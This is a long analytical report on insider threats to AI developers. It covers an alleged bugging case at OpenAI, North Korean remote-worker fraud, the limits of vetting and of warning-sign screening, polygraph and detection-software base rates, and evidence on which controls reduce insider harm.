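If the allegations against Alzabarah are right, his job did not require users' private data, but he could read it on Twitter's systems. Restricting that access would have protected the data without anyone having to guess which engineer a foreign government might approach. Twitter also let him know it suspected him while he was still free to travel.

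### Abdulrahman Alfozan at OpenAI

On 9 October 2026 the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi national who had worked at OpenAI as an engineer since July 2025. Prosecutors accuse him of hiding a recording device in a conference room that executives used. His lawyers are contesting the case, and no jury has heard the allegations.

The charge is using, or trying to use, a device to intercept spoken communications, which carries up to five years in prison. It is not a charge of espionage or theft of trade secrets. The Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) sets out much of the complaint, and Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Charged Over Alleged Hidden Recording Device* (2026), a news site's summary, adds details from the BBC. The allegations run as follows:

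- Between 17 August and 16 September, Alfozan used a workplace tool to ask where executives and outside partners held their meetings, and what was on a room's calendar that day.
- Between 24 and 30 September, a chatbot account linked to his wife, which shared several identifiers with his own, submitted prompts about how to build, hide and remotely control an audio recorder.
- On about 28 September, he plugged a recorder wrapped in toilet paper into a USB port on the back of the conference room's television. OpenAI staff found it on 30 September.
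- On 5 October, he went into the room and appeared to look behind the television. The same day, security staff opened an unattended bag in another room and found his wallet, his identification and a similar recorder.

Alfozan was not authorized to enter the conference room or attend meetings there, according to the complaint. Those meetings often covered unpublished research, product plans and dealings with governments. *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device* (Tucker, 2026) reports that the room had no camera when the device was placed there. Cameras elsewhere in the office had recorded Alfozan nearby almost a dozen times in September. OpenAI then put a camera in the room, which allegedly filmed him on 5 October. The company says it used its own AI models to study the device and identify who had planted it.

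OpenAI handled its suspicions differently from Twitter. After finding the device, it kept watching and went to the FBI, which arrested Alfozan three days before he was due to fly to Saudi Arabia on a one-way ticket. But the discovery seems to have been partly luck, since somebody had to look behind a television. The alleged questions about executives' meetings had started six weeks earlier, but new engineers often ask where meetings are, so alerts on such questions would mostly be false alarms.

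#### The claims about Saudi Arabia

Prosecutors made their claims about Saudi Arabia later, while trying to keep Alfozan in jail. According to the Associated Press' *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room* (2026), they said he had been in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, who repeatedly tried to recruit him for a new AI venture in Saudi Arabia. Alfozan allegedly replied that he would not leave OpenAI until his shares had vested. Prosecutors also said that a Saudi military official had paid for Alfozan's wife and baby son to leave the country the day after his arrest.

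His lawyers say he bought the one-way tickets more than two weeks before the alleged installation, because the family planned to spend his paternity leave in Saudi Arabia. He had lived in the US for 15 years, was a permanent resident and had a citizenship interview the following month. On 19 October, Magistrate Judge Alex Tse refused to release him and asked whether the Saudi government might repay him if he fled and lost his bond.

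By late November, prosecutors said they had found hundreds of audio files on Alfozan's personal computer, including dozens recorded at OpenAI throughout September. Many contained discussion of what "may be trade secrets", according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026), which relays CNBC's reporting. If the OpenAI recordings were made throughout September, most of them must have come from something other than the device behind the television, which was there for only the last few days of the month. Prosecutors also allege that he uploaded files to Dropbox, an online storage service, and photographed confidential documents, according to Moon's *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* (2026).

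The defence replied that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that Alfozan was stealing trade secrets or working as an unregistered Saudi agent. On 24 November Tse allowed Alfozan's release on a $1 million bond, with an ankle monitor. The judge remarked that the case did not, at that point, involve a "spy story", as reported in AFP's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026). Jury selection is due to begin on 20 January 2027. Prosecutors have said the investigation is still active and could lead to more charges, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI Employee Accused of Planting Device Had Saudi Backing* (2026).

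Even if every allegation is true, it isn't clear whether the engineer volunteered, was recruited or was planted. He might have collected secrets to impress a future employer, or the royal contact might have asked for them. Prosecutors date the messages to 2025 and 2026, a period that includes the months before he joined OpenAI, so the public claims don't rule out that he was planted there. Nothing made public so far shows that anyone in Saudi Arabia asked him to record a meeting.

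#### OpenAI's statement about the weights

OpenAI said in October that it had "no indications of this individual inappropriately accessing or exfiltrating model weights", and said the same of source code and customer data. Some coverage, including *The charged OpenAI engineer had a one-way ticket out of the US* (Constantin, 2026), stated flatly that nobody had taken any weights. OpenAI's statement was weaker, describing what the company had found "at this time", a few days after the arrest and about six weeks before the reports of Dropbox uploads.

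The statement also leaves out conversations, which the device was meant to record. A recorder in a meeting room is a good way to learn which training methods worked, which failed and what the company plans to try next, though it is poorly suited to stealing a file of several terabytes.

### North Korean remote workers

Placement is rare in the older collections, but North Korea has done it on a large scale. Thousands of North Korean IT workers, many of them living in China or Russia, have applied for remote jobs under false identities. The US government says the wages help pay for the country's weapons programmes. The scheme usually works like this:

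1. The worker takes an American's identity, by theft or by paying to borrow it, and builds a CV around it.
2. The worker gets through remote interviews, sometimes with an altered photograph or a stand-in.
3. The employer posts a laptop to an address in the US, where a paid helper keeps it running alongside dozens of others. Investigators call such a place a laptop farm.
4. The worker controls the laptop from abroad, so the employer sees an American internet address.

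Christina Chapman ran a laptop farm at her home in Arizona. Her operation helped North Korean workers get jobs at 309 US companies and brought in more than $17 million. In July 2025 a judge sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison.

KnowBe4, a security company that trains other companies' staff to spot deception, was deceived in the same way in 2024. It hired a software engineer after four video interviews and a background check, which came back clean because the engineer was using a real American's identity. The company noticed only when the new employee's laptop began loading malware.

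Most of these workers seem to want the salary, and some do the job competently for months. But they also get an employee's access. Prosecutors said in 2025 that one scheme had gained access to restricted technical data at a California defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment. The FBI has warned that some workers copy their employer's source code and threaten to publish it unless the employer pays.

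North Korea would probably find it hard to plant a senior researcher at a frontier developer, because such people usually have publications, former supervisors and colleagues who have met them, and a stolen identity provides none of these. Remote engineering jobs at contractors are more likely openings, since an interviewer may never meet the applicant. A developer can require contractors to check identity documents in person and to hand over laptops face to face. This takes a plane ticket or a visit to a local office, and it defeats most versions of the scheme.

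### What vetting can find

An ordinary background check looks for problems that existing records can reveal, such as a conviction, an invented degree or an omitted job. It can also confirm that an identity is real, but the KnowBe4 case shows that this is of little use unless someone also confirms that the identity belongs to the applicant.

Checks before hiring work best against planted insiders, who made up 6% of CPNI's cases. They may also deter some people from applying. The case collections can't show how many people were deterred or rejected, because those people never became insiders.

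Vetting before hiring offers much less protection against later recruitment. The research engineer in CERT's case had committed no offence when his employer hired him. If the charges against Alfozan are true, a check in July 2025 would probably still have found an engineer with 15 years in the US, degrees from good universities and permanent residence.

Continuous vetting tries to deal with this by repeating the checks automatically. The US government used to reinvestigate people with security clearances every five or ten years, but it now searches criminal, financial and travel records throughout their employment. This can reveal an arrest or a sudden debt within days instead of years.

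Vetting still relies on warning signs appearing in records. Saudi money for Abouammo went partly through a relative's account in Lebanon, and the research engineer in CERT's case also had his payments sent to relatives. Financial checks are even less useful because most recent spies, according to PERSEREC, received no payment. Snowden, Schulte and Teixeira all held clearances, and Montes passed a polygraph while working for Cuba.

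A private company can learn much less about its employees than a government can. It can't search travel or intelligence records, and American law generally requires an employee's permission before an employer buys a background report. A developer that tried to copy government vetting could end up reading its employees' social media and guessing who is a risk, which would upset people and reveal little.

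The effort might be better spent making it easy for employees to report approaches from outsiders. Collins and colleagues recommend that employees tell their employer about foreign travel, consulting work and job offers from competitors. They also suggest giving travellers a laptop that holds only what they need for the trip. Recruiters often try several people, most of them honest, so someone may report an approach even though a determined spy will not.

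In 2017 Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer, arranged for a GE Aviation engineer to be invited to give a talk in China, an invitation much like the one CERT's research engineer received. The FBI and the company found out, and the engineer agreed to help them. Police arrested Xu in 2018 when he travelled to Belgium expecting to meet the engineer, and an American court later sentenced him to 20 years in prison. The engineer might have been less willing to help if he had thought his employer already regarded him as a traitor.

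### Foreign ties and the China Initiative

There is a reasonable case for looking harder at foreign ties. In three-quarters of the foreign thefts CERT studied, the beneficiary was in the insider's country of birth, and none of the 18 people in contact with a foreign organisation during the theft was born in the US. PERSEREC also found more divided loyalties after 1990. Governments can appeal to patriotism, and some can threaten relatives who still live in the home country, so an employee with family abroad may face pressure that colleagues do not.

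But such ties are very common in AI. MacroPolo, an American think tank, estimated that 38% of the top AI researchers at US institutions in 2022 had taken their first degree in China, slightly more than had taken it in the US. A rule that treats a Chinese background as a warning sign would flag more than a third of a developer's best researchers, nearly all of them innocent. It would also miss native-born volunteers like Walker.

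In November 2018 the US Justice Department started the China Initiative, a programme to prosecute economic espionage and theft of trade secrets for China. *MIT Technology Review* examined 77 of its cases in 2021. Nearly 90% of the defendants were of Chinese heritage, and only about a quarter of the people charged had been convicted, though many cases were still open. Only 19 of the 77 cases included a charge under the Economic Espionage Act, the main law against stealing trade secrets. Many others accused academics of failing to disclose links to China.

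Some of those prosecutions failed. The government accused Anming Hu, an engineering professor at the University of Tennessee, of hiding his work for a Chinese university. The first trial ended without a verdict, and a judge then acquitted him in September 2021. Prosecutors charged Gang Chen of MIT with similar offences and dropped the case a year later, after learning that he had not been required to disclose the links. The department ended the programme in February 2022. It said it had found no racial bias in the prosecutions, but accepted that the programme had given a harmful impression of treating people with ties to China differently.

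The harm went beyond the defendants. Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities in 2021 and 2022, and found that 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61% had thought about leaving the country. Worried scientists may have been more likely to respond, and those who had thought about leaving may not leave. Even so, a security programme that drives good researchers abroad can lose algorithmic secrets without any theft, because those researchers take what they know with them.

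On balance, the evidence supports asking about specific foreign ties rather than ancestry. A paid role at a foreign company or an undisclosed offer from a foreign government is relevant to a developer wherever the employee comes from. Linwei Ding's secret jobs would have been a good reason to investigate him, but not his birthplace. American employment law also generally forbids employers to discriminate by national origin.

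### What the US government offers and asks

In 2026 the US government began to treat the security of AI companies as a matter for its intelligence agencies. President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 on 5 June (Council on Foreign Relations, *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*). Most of the memo is about getting national security agencies to adopt AI faster. It also requires those agencies to protect frontier models, and the data centres that run them, from foreign adversaries (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*).

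According to Vladimir Ovchinsky's Russian-language summary, *Меморандум Трампа об ИИ* (2026), the memorandum directs the defence secretary, the head of the NSA and other officials to work with companies on security protocols against the theft or copying of advanced models. A presidential memorandum gives orders to government agencies and does not by itself bind private companies, so a developer takes part by choice or because a contract requires it.

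On 29 September Trump ordered agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). When officials said that Alfozan had targeted OpenAI's "super intelligence technology", they were using the new official term for AI and did not necessarily mean a system far beyond human ability. A few days later, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

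Constantin also connects the Alfozan prosecution to a presidential memorandum on American leadership in superintelligence. The Justice Department's counterintelligence section assisted with the case, and Clayton used the arrest to argue for the new force. The case at least shows that developers who find something can expect a quick investigation and attention from senior officials. The drawback of that attention is that officials were calling the arrest a national security matter before anyone had heard a defence, and six weeks later the judge saw no espionage in the charge.

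Help before an incident is less developed. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 experts from industry, government and civil society what the field should work on. The resulting agenda includes sharing classified threat intelligence with AI companies, and vetting designed for people with access to sensitive AI capabilities. Information sharing came second among the priorities the experts rated most important, while vetting was not in the top ten.

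If an intelligence agency learns that a foreign service is trying to recruit a developer's engineers, a warning could protect the company without requiring it to investigate hundreds of people. But the company needs enough information to act fairly. If an official says only that an employee is a concern, the company can dismiss that person without finding out whether the official was right. Any government vetting scheme for AI staff would therefore need to give people reasons where it can, and let them appeal to somebody outside the agency that made the decision.

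## How well warning signs predict an insider act

Vetting looks for signs of trouble in records. Managers, colleagues and monitoring software can also look for them in how people behave at work. The case for doing so seems strong, because so many past insiders had worried somebody beforehand. Step by step, the argument goes:

1. Most known insiders showed warning signs before they acted.
2. Somebody could have noticed those signs in time to step in.
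3. An employee who shows the signs is therefore likely to do harm.
4. So an employer that watches for the signs will find its insiders without accusing many innocent people.

The case collections contain plenty of evidence that insiders showed warning signs, but almost none on how many harmless people show the same signs. Without that evidence, we can't tell how well the signs predict an insider act.

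### The critical path

The best-known account of the signs comes from Shaw and Sellers, in *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks*, which the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence* published in 2015. They describe four stages on the way to a hostile act:

1. Predispositions: the person arrives with a condition that affects judgment, trouble getting on with others, a history of breaking rules or ties to an adversary. Police had arrested John Walker for burgling a petrol station, and a judge let him choose between jail and enlisting.
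2. Stressors: something goes wrong at work, at home or with money. Thomas Dolce, a civilian employee of the US Army, did most of his spying during the three years in which his wife was dying of cancer.
3. Concerning behaviour: the person breaks security rules, quarrels with colleagues or hides foreign travel. Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spied for Moscow, hacked into his supervisor's computer.
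4. A poor response from the organisation: managers ignore the behaviour, or react so harshly that they make things worse. One company dismissed its chief information officer for spying on executives' messages. Several years later he attacked its systems, and said the security staff had humiliated him.

CERT's MERIT model covers only sabotage, while the critical path is also meant to cover espionage, leaks and workplace violence. Shaw and Sellers say that risk grows as the factors accumulate, that very few employees show all of them, and that good management can take a person off the path. They offer the critical path mainly for assessing people who have already come to attention, and they admit that the ability to predict who will do harm is "not well established".

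In one study, 92% of insiders had a bad experience at work, such as a poor performance review, before they gave secrets to a foreign government. In another, 20 of 24 convicted American spies had difficulties with alcohol. In 31% of insider attacks on financial firms, somebody else had specific information about the insider's plans or activities, which is some evidence that people could have stepped in.

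The 92% figure and the claim that the stages tend to come in this order both rest on a single unpublished analysis from 2010. Shaw and Sellers also write that dismissed employees committed more than 80% of the sabotage of critical infrastructure systems. That is hard to reconcile with the joint Secret Service and CERT study of 2005, in which employers had fired only about 14 of the 49 saboteurs.

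Shaw has kept developing the model with security practitioners, and its list of stressors now includes mergers, redundancies and the Covid-19 pandemic (*Implications of the Critical Pathway to Insider Risk for current personnel security*). Each addition makes the model fit more past cases, but also more harmless people, and a pandemic puts stress on almost everyone. Analysts can now turn the path into a risk score, which takes about two hours with one tool and 20 minutes with another. Shaw still calls the model a "useful heuristic" and not a definitive method. That modesty seems right, since Martin and Mercer observe in *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025) that many established practices in the field have only a limited basis in evidence.

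### What the case files leave out

The 92% is the chance that someone had a bad experience at work, given that they were an insider. An employer needs to know the reverse, which is the chance that someone is an insider, given that they have had a bad experience at work:

chance that a person with the sign is an insider = insiders with the sign ÷ everyone with the sign

Suppose a company has 5,000 staff, five of whom are insiders, and that 92% of the insiders and half of the honest staff have had a poor review or a serious quarrel. About 4.6 insiders then have this warning sign, but so do about 2,498 honest people. An employee with the sign therefore has a 0.18% chance of being an insider, compared with 0.1% for an employee picked at random. The sign nearly doubles the odds, but too many honest people have it for it to be useful in finding insiders.

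The figure of one half is a guess, because researchers who collect only insider cases never count the honest employees with poor reviews. Statisticians call this problem selection on the outcome, because the researchers chose their cases by how they ended. To fix it, researchers would need to collect the same information, in the same way, about similar employees who did no harm.

Even the reported share of insiders who showed warning signs is probably too high. Someone who drinks, quarrels and boasts is easier to catch than someone who works quietly. Investigators also search much harder for signs after an arrest, and the colleagues they interview recall odd remarks they had forgotten. Shaw and Sellers mention that Ana Montes once left an urgent Pentagon meeting during a crisis and that she alienated colleagues. That is little evidence from 16 years of spying, and most large offices probably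 have a few people who fit the description.

Signs also vary with the type of crime, and thieves show dissatisfaction much less often than saboteurs. The technical signs of theft may come too late. Hanley and colleagues warn that many of the traces they studied would have shown an attack already under way or finished.

### Five insiders among 5,000 staff

A better detector would combine many signs. Suppose one catches 90% of insider threats and wrongly flags only 1% of everyone else. It would be an exceptionally good detector, and calling it 99% accurate would be fair.

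Among 5,000 staff with five insiders, it correctly flags 4.5 people on average. It also flags 1% of the other 4,995, which is about 50 people. So only about one flagged person in 12 is an insider. The result depends heavily on the base rate, the share of the whole population that commits the act:

| Insiders among 5,000 staff | Correct alarms | False alarms | Chance that a flagged person is an insider |
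|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 45 | 50 | 48% |
| 5 | 4.5 | 50 | 8% |
| 1 | 0.9 | 50 | 2% |

Nobody knows the true base rate at an AI developer, or at almost any other employer. Five in 5,000 may well be too high for serious theft or espionage. With five insiders, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.09% for half of the alarms to be correct.

The 1% false positive rate also needs a time period. A security team can cope with a detector that wrongly flags 1% of honest staff each year. If it flags 1% every working day, the team gets about 12,500 false alarms a year and will probably soon stop reading them.

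The detector still shrinks the search from 5,000 people to about 55, and each person flagged has about an 8% chance of being an insider, compared with 0.1% before. Whether that is good enough depends on how the employer responds. One analyst could check the access logs of all 55 in less than six weeks, at half a day per person, whereas dismissing them all would damage the careers of about 50 innocent people.

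### The same arithmetic for polygraphs

The US government has faced this choice with the polygraph, a machine that records heart rate and other bodily responses while a person answers questions. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) works through an imaginary group of 10,000 government employees, ten of them spies. Examiners can set the test to catch most of the spies or to limit false alarms:

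| Setting | Spies who fail the test | Spies who pass | Loyal employees who fail | Chance that a person who fails is a spy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catch most spies | 8 | 2 | 1,598 | 0.5% |
| Limit false alarms | 2 | 8 | 39 | 5% |

At the stricter setting, the test classifies more than 99.5% of people correctly but misses eight out of ten spies. Overall accuracy is a poor measure when almost everyone is innocent, because a test that passed everybody would be right 99.9% of the time.

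The table assumes an "accuracy index" of 0.90, which means that a randomly chosen spy looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen loyal employee 90% of the time. The Council thought this was better than anyone could expect from real screening. The 57 studies it used to estimate accuracy all concerned specific incidents, usually mock crimes. An answer to "Did you take the file home yesterday?" is easier to judge than an answer to whether someone has ever revealed anything to anybody. Spies can also train to beat the test, and Aldrich Ames, who sold CIA secrets to Moscow, passed his.

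The Council concluded that polygraphs were not accurate enough for federal agencies to rely on in screening employees. It accepted that they might deter some people and persuade others to confess, partly because people believe they work. But it warned that overconfidence in the test could lead agencies to relax other precautions. It said that if agencies do use polygraphs for screening, a failed test should lead only to a detailed investigation, never directly to action against the employee. Doctors sometimes use weak screening tests too, but they can usually follow up with a more accurate test, and no such test exists for the polygraph.

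An employer can reduce the number of false alarms by testing fewer people. The US Energy Department, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, narrowed its screening from more than 20,000 employees to between 2,000 and 2,500 in 2006–2007, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*. At the more sensitive setting in the Council's table, that would cut false alarms from about 3,200 to 400 or fewer. Each person who fails is more likely to be a spy only if spies are more common in the smaller group, which is plausible if its members have access to the most valuable secrets. CERT's 30-day email rule also narrows the search, because it applies only to departing employees.

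### Tests of detection software

Researchers have tested monitoring software on real staff records, but they had to use fictional insiders. The main early test is *Detecting Insider Threats in a Real Corporate Database of Computer Usage Activity* (Senator, Goldberg and colleagues, 2013). It used records that DARPA, the US military's research agency, had obtained on about 5,500 people at an organisation it could not name. Software on their computers logged about 1,000 actions per person per day, including logins, emails, web visits, printing and file copying.

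A separate team led by CERT wrote fictional insider plots based on past cases and added the plotters' actions to the records of real employees. In the main plot, three colleagues secretly stole files to start their own company. The researchers scored each "user-day", one person's activity on one day, by how unusual it looked, and didn't know what the CERT team had planted until they had submitted their results. The records for September 2012 contained 98 planted user-days across 13 people.

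| Detector, September 2012 | Accuracy index | Planted days in the top 50 | In the top 500 | In the top 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General detector of unusual behaviour | 0.970 | 2 | 3 | 72 |
| Detector for a leader who recruits colleagues to steal | 0.806 | 9 | 43 | 48 |

The general detector's index of 0.970 is well above what the Council assumed for the polygraph, but an analyst with time to check only its top 50 user-days would have found two planted ones and 48 that belonged to apparently innocent staff. To find 72 planted ones, the analyst would have had to check 5,000 user-days.

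The specialised detector has the lower index, but would have been much more useful to an analyst with limited time. The planted plot closely resembled the pattern it was built to find, which gave it an advantage. Even so, it ignored 33 of the 98 planted days completely because they didn't fit its assumptions, so a company that bought it would be well protected against only one kind of thief.

The general detector worked by combining many weak clues. When Senator and colleagues removed the 29 weakest, its index fell from 0.970 to 0.793. A manager watching for two or three obvious signs would miss most of these combinations. But a score built from 83 measurements is hard to explain to an employee who asks why security is asking questions.

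Goldberg, Young and colleagues got steadier results from a longer test, reported in *Insider Threat Detection in PRODIGAL* (2017). They used 16 months of the same organisation's records, with 54 planted plots of 28 kinds. The best detector changed from month to month, and the researchers could identify it only afterwards, so they combined the detectors into one ranking. This ranking had an average index of 0.85, usually came close to the month's best detector, and generally beat the detectors designed for particular crimes.

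Goldberg and colleagues argue convincingly that an analyst doesn't need to find every planted user-day, because one solid lead may be enough to uncover the rest of a plot. In October 2012, the best detector ranked the first lead for one plot 13th and the first lead for another 17th, out of about 150,000 user-days. An analyst could check the top 17 in a week or two, but would have had to know which detector to trust that month.

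In these tests, Goldberg and colleagues could not measure the true false alarm rate, the number an employer most needs, because nobody knew whether any of the real employees were also doing something wrong. The planted plots came largely from the experience of people who study known cases. So the tests measure how well software finds insiders like those already caught, and a new kind of insider might be harder to detect.

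Much of the other research simulates ordinary employees as well as insiders. According to the survey *Deep Learning for Insider Threat Detection* (2020), no comprehensive set of real insider data was publicly available, so it illustrated the problem with artificial data from CERT. One simulated insider in that data performs 42,438 actions, of which four are malicious. *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework Combining Multi-Agent Simulation, Layered SIEM Correlation* (2026) used simulated agents to act out five insider scenarios. Simulation can test inexpensively whether a method works as designed, without exposing real employees' data. It is much less useful for estimating how many honest engineers the method would flag, because real engineers sometimes behave unusually for reasons the simulation doesn't include.

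### Jack Teixeira's colleagues

The arithmetic applies to screening a whole workforce for people who might do harm. But many insider disasters happened after colleagues saw something serious and did not pass it on.

Jack Teixeira did IT support for an Air National Guard intelligence unit in Massachusetts and began sharing classified information on the chat platform Discord in 2022. That September, colleagues saw him writing notes from classified material on paper. They asked whether he had shredded the notes but did not check. In October his supervisors told him to stop his "deep dives" into intelligence he did not need for his job. In January 2023 someone saw him reading such material again. The FBI arrested him in April, and a judge later sentenced him to 15 years in prison.

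The Air Force Inspector General found that members of the unit knew of up to four suspicious incidents. A few knew most of what had happened but deliberately withheld some of it from security officers because they feared an overreaction. The Inspector General concluded that the leak would probably have ended months earlier if any of them had reported everything they knew. The Air National Guard disciplined 15 people, from sergeants to colonels, and removed the commander of the intelligence wing, according to MPR News' *The Air National Guard disciplines 15 members* (2023).

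Teixeira had already broken a rule about access, so his supervisors could have restricted his access without predicting whether he would leak anything. The restriction would have been fair even if he had only been curious.

This case was also selected for its outcome. Nobody has counted the other airmen who read more classified material than they should have, were warned and never leaked anything. But ignoring a direct order about classified material is surely much rarer among honest staff than a quarrel or a poor review, and a sign is more informative when few honest people show it. Suppose half of insiders show a particular sign, but only one honest employee in 10,000 does. Among the same 5,000 staff, it would flag 2.5 insiders and 0.5 honest people on average, so five out of six flags would be correct, but it would miss half of the insiders.

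### Why organisations ignore red flags

Teixeira's unit was not unusual in ignoring warning signs. In *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, Bunn and Sagan (2014) collected failures from armies, banks, intelligence agencies and other organisations so that nuclear facilities could learn from them. According to CISAC's *Insider threats often ignored*, they later wrote that the most striking lesson was "the sheer scale of the red flags" that organisations can ignore.

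Their most detailed example is Nidal Hasan, a US Army psychiatrist who shot dead 13 people at Fort Hood, Texas, in 2009. Over several years, Hasan had defended suicide bombers and Osama bin Laden in front of colleagues and supervisors. An FBI-led task force also had emails between him and a foreign terrorist. Bunn and Sagan, drawing on work by the political scientist Amy Zegart, give several reasons why nobody removed him:

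- Removing an officer was slow and involved a great deal of work for whoever started the process.
- The Army wanted to keep psychiatrists.
- Detailed notes on his behaviour stayed at each local post, and the Army destroyed them when he moved on.
- His formal evaluations consisted mostly of yes-or-no questions, and supervisors were under pressure not to give bad ratings. Every evaluation was positive, although he was very poor at his job.

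Each person involved had a sensible reason to leave the problem to somebody else. More training in recognising warning signs would have done little to change that, because the signs were already obvious.

Bunn and Sagan also describe a belief they call "not in my organization". Casinos and diamond mines assume that some employees will steal, but organisations that think of their staff as a carefully chosen elite are more inclined to assume that everyone is loyal, and managers may trust people simply because they like them. AI developers, which hire a small number of sought-after researchers, could easily do the same.

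The assassination of Indian Prime Minister Indira Gandhi in 1984 shows the risk of reading too much into warning signs. After the Indian army attacked Sikh separatists in the Golden Temple that year, officials proposed moving her Sikh bodyguards to the outer perimeter of her home. She refused, and two of them killed her. One was her favourite guard, so misplaced trust may have played a part. But the officials' proposal was based on the guards' religion, which the loyal Sikh guards shared, so it looks like a good predictor only in hindsight.

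Some insiders give no sign that watching their moods at work could reveal, because they have no intention of doing harm until someone forces them. Bunn and Sagan describe a 2004 robbery in Northern Ireland in which thieves took the families of two bank managers hostage, and the managers helped the thieves get £26 million from the vault.

### Responding to a sign without accusing anyone

The best reply to the arithmetic is that an employer can respond to a warning sign in ways that do little harm to an innocent person. If Dolce's managers had offered him leave and counselling while his wife was ill, that would have been kind whether or not he was likely to spy. When a manager responds to a false alarm by offering help with debt or drinking, the main effect is that someone who was never going to steal anything gets help.

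Shaw points to many cases in which therapy did not prevent an insider act, and urges security managers not to assume that an employee in therapy is no longer a risk. That advice is reasonable, but if staff learn that seeing a therapist is recorded in a security file, some will stop going. It seems better to keep support services such as therapy separate from security, except where there is an immediate danger.

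For signs that point more directly to harm, a reasonable response has several levels:

- A weak sign, such as a run of bad moods, calls for a conversation with a manager and nothing more.
- An unusual computer record calls for an analyst to look for an ordinary explanation, such as a new project, in records the company already keeps.
- A breach of an access rule calls for a prompt review of that access, whatever the motive.
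- Evidence of copying or deception calls for a proper investigation, in which the employee gets a chance to answer.

An organisation can also choose the wrong restriction. After Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst, had a violent outburst, the Army took away her weapon but let her keep her access to classified information, according to Shaw and Sellers. By then she had already given WikiLeaks a huge number of documents, so removing her access could only have prevented further leaks.

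People from different departments also need to be able to combine what they know. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) includes an insider threat programme with a multidisciplinary incident team, and describes bringing technical and non-technical information together in one place. Such a team might have connected the four incidents in Teixeira's unit if his colleagues had reported them. They kept quiet because they expected an overreaction, so a reputation for restraint may lead to more reports than urging staff to be vigilant.

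A central team also sees a lot of private information about people who have done nothing wrong. The company can limit the harm by recording why the team opened each file and by deleting, after a fixed period, any file that turned up no wrongdoing. Otherwise an engineer who set off a false alarm could lose a promotion months later because somebody remembers that security investigated them.

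## Which controls have been shown to reduce insider harm

Detecting suspicious behaviour reduces harm only if someone then stops the theft, and the tests of detection software did not examine whether that happened. To show that a control reduced insider harm, a researcher needs to measure the harm itself, such as the amount of money that went missing, and compare workplaces that have the control with similar ones that lack it, or with the same workplaces before they had it.

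The number of alerts is a poor measure of harm. Suppose a company's monitoring software raises 200 alerts in its first year and 100 in its second. Theft may have halved, or staff may have learned what sets off an alert, or an analyst tired of false alarms may have made the software less sensitive.

### Kinds of evidence, from strongest to weakest

1. Field experiment: researchers choose at random which workplaces get the control. With enough workplaces, chance evens out the other differences between them. Greenberg's pay-cut study was a field experiment, but with only one factory for each treatment.
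2. Natural experiment: an employer introduces the control in some places before others, for reasons that have nothing to do with how much people steal there. Researchers then have to show that the order really was unrelated to theft.
3. Correlation across firms: researchers compare organisations that have the control with organisations that don't. Stubben and Welch's study of internal reporting belongs here. The two groups usually differ in other ways too, and researchers can adjust only for the differences they have measured.
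4. Retrospective judgement: someone reads past cases and decides which controls would have stopped them.
5. Expert opinion: experienced people recommend the control without pointing to any measurement.

A sample record from Hanley and colleagues' study of theft cases is an example of retrospective judgement. An employee resigned after being refused a raise and a transfer, then downloaded confidential information and sent it to a home computer. Under "prevention", the reviewer suggested restricting access after an employee resigns. That is sensible advice, but the reviewer already knew that the theft had followed the resignation.

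A large, careful correlational study can still be better evidence than a tiny experiment. Expert opinion is also useful, since for many controls employers have no other evidence.

### Theft monitoring in 392 restaurants

*Cleaning House* (Pierce, Snow and McAfee, 2013), the best study of monitoring inside companies, covers waiters at 392 restaurants from five chains in 38 American states. Between March 2010 and February 2012, the restaurants began using Restaurant Guard, a program that searches their till records for signs of theft and sends managers a weekly report naming the staff involved.

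The most common trick in the data was the "wagon wheel". After a customer pays cash for a drink, the waiter uses the computer to move that drink to the bill of a new customer who has ordered the same thing. The waiter then reprints the first bill without the drink and pockets the difference. Waiters also cancelled sales or marked meals as free after customers had paid.

The restaurants did not all get the software at once, so Pierce and colleagues could use a method called difference-in-differences:

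effect = change in restaurants that got the software − change over the same weeks in restaurants still without it

The subtraction removes anything that affected all the restaurants, such as a busy holiday season. The software company, NCR, also ran its detection rules on records from before the installation, so the researchers could see suspected thefts that the managers never saw.

| Weekly figure per restaurant | Average | Change after installation |
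|---|---|---|
| Theft flagged by the software | $108 | Down by about $24 (22%) |
| Total revenue | $43,697 | Up by $2,975 (about 7%) |
| Drink sales | $8,879 | Up by $927 (about 10.5%) |
| Tips as a share of the bill | 14.8% | Up by 0.3 percentage points |

The reduction in flagged theft grew from $7 a week in the first month to $48 a week in the third, although the records for some restaurants did not cover a third month. This is some evidence that the reduction was not just the result of a brief scare that wore off.

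Flagged theft is the dollar total of the software's alerts. NCR applied the same rules before and after installation, so the software did not become less sensitive. But waiters who learned which tricks it could spot may have switched to others. The revenue figures help check for this, because waiters who had only switched tricks would not have brought in more money for the restaurant.

The rise in revenue was more than 100 times the fall in flagged theft. The software reported only blatant cases, so it may have stopped a lot of theft that it never flagged. Waiters may also have sold more and served customers better to replace the money they could no longer steal, and Pierce and colleagues think the rise in tips supports this. The published version of *Cleaning House* also discusses other explanations, including a general feeling among staff that managers were watching. The study therefore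 doesn't show how much total theft fell.

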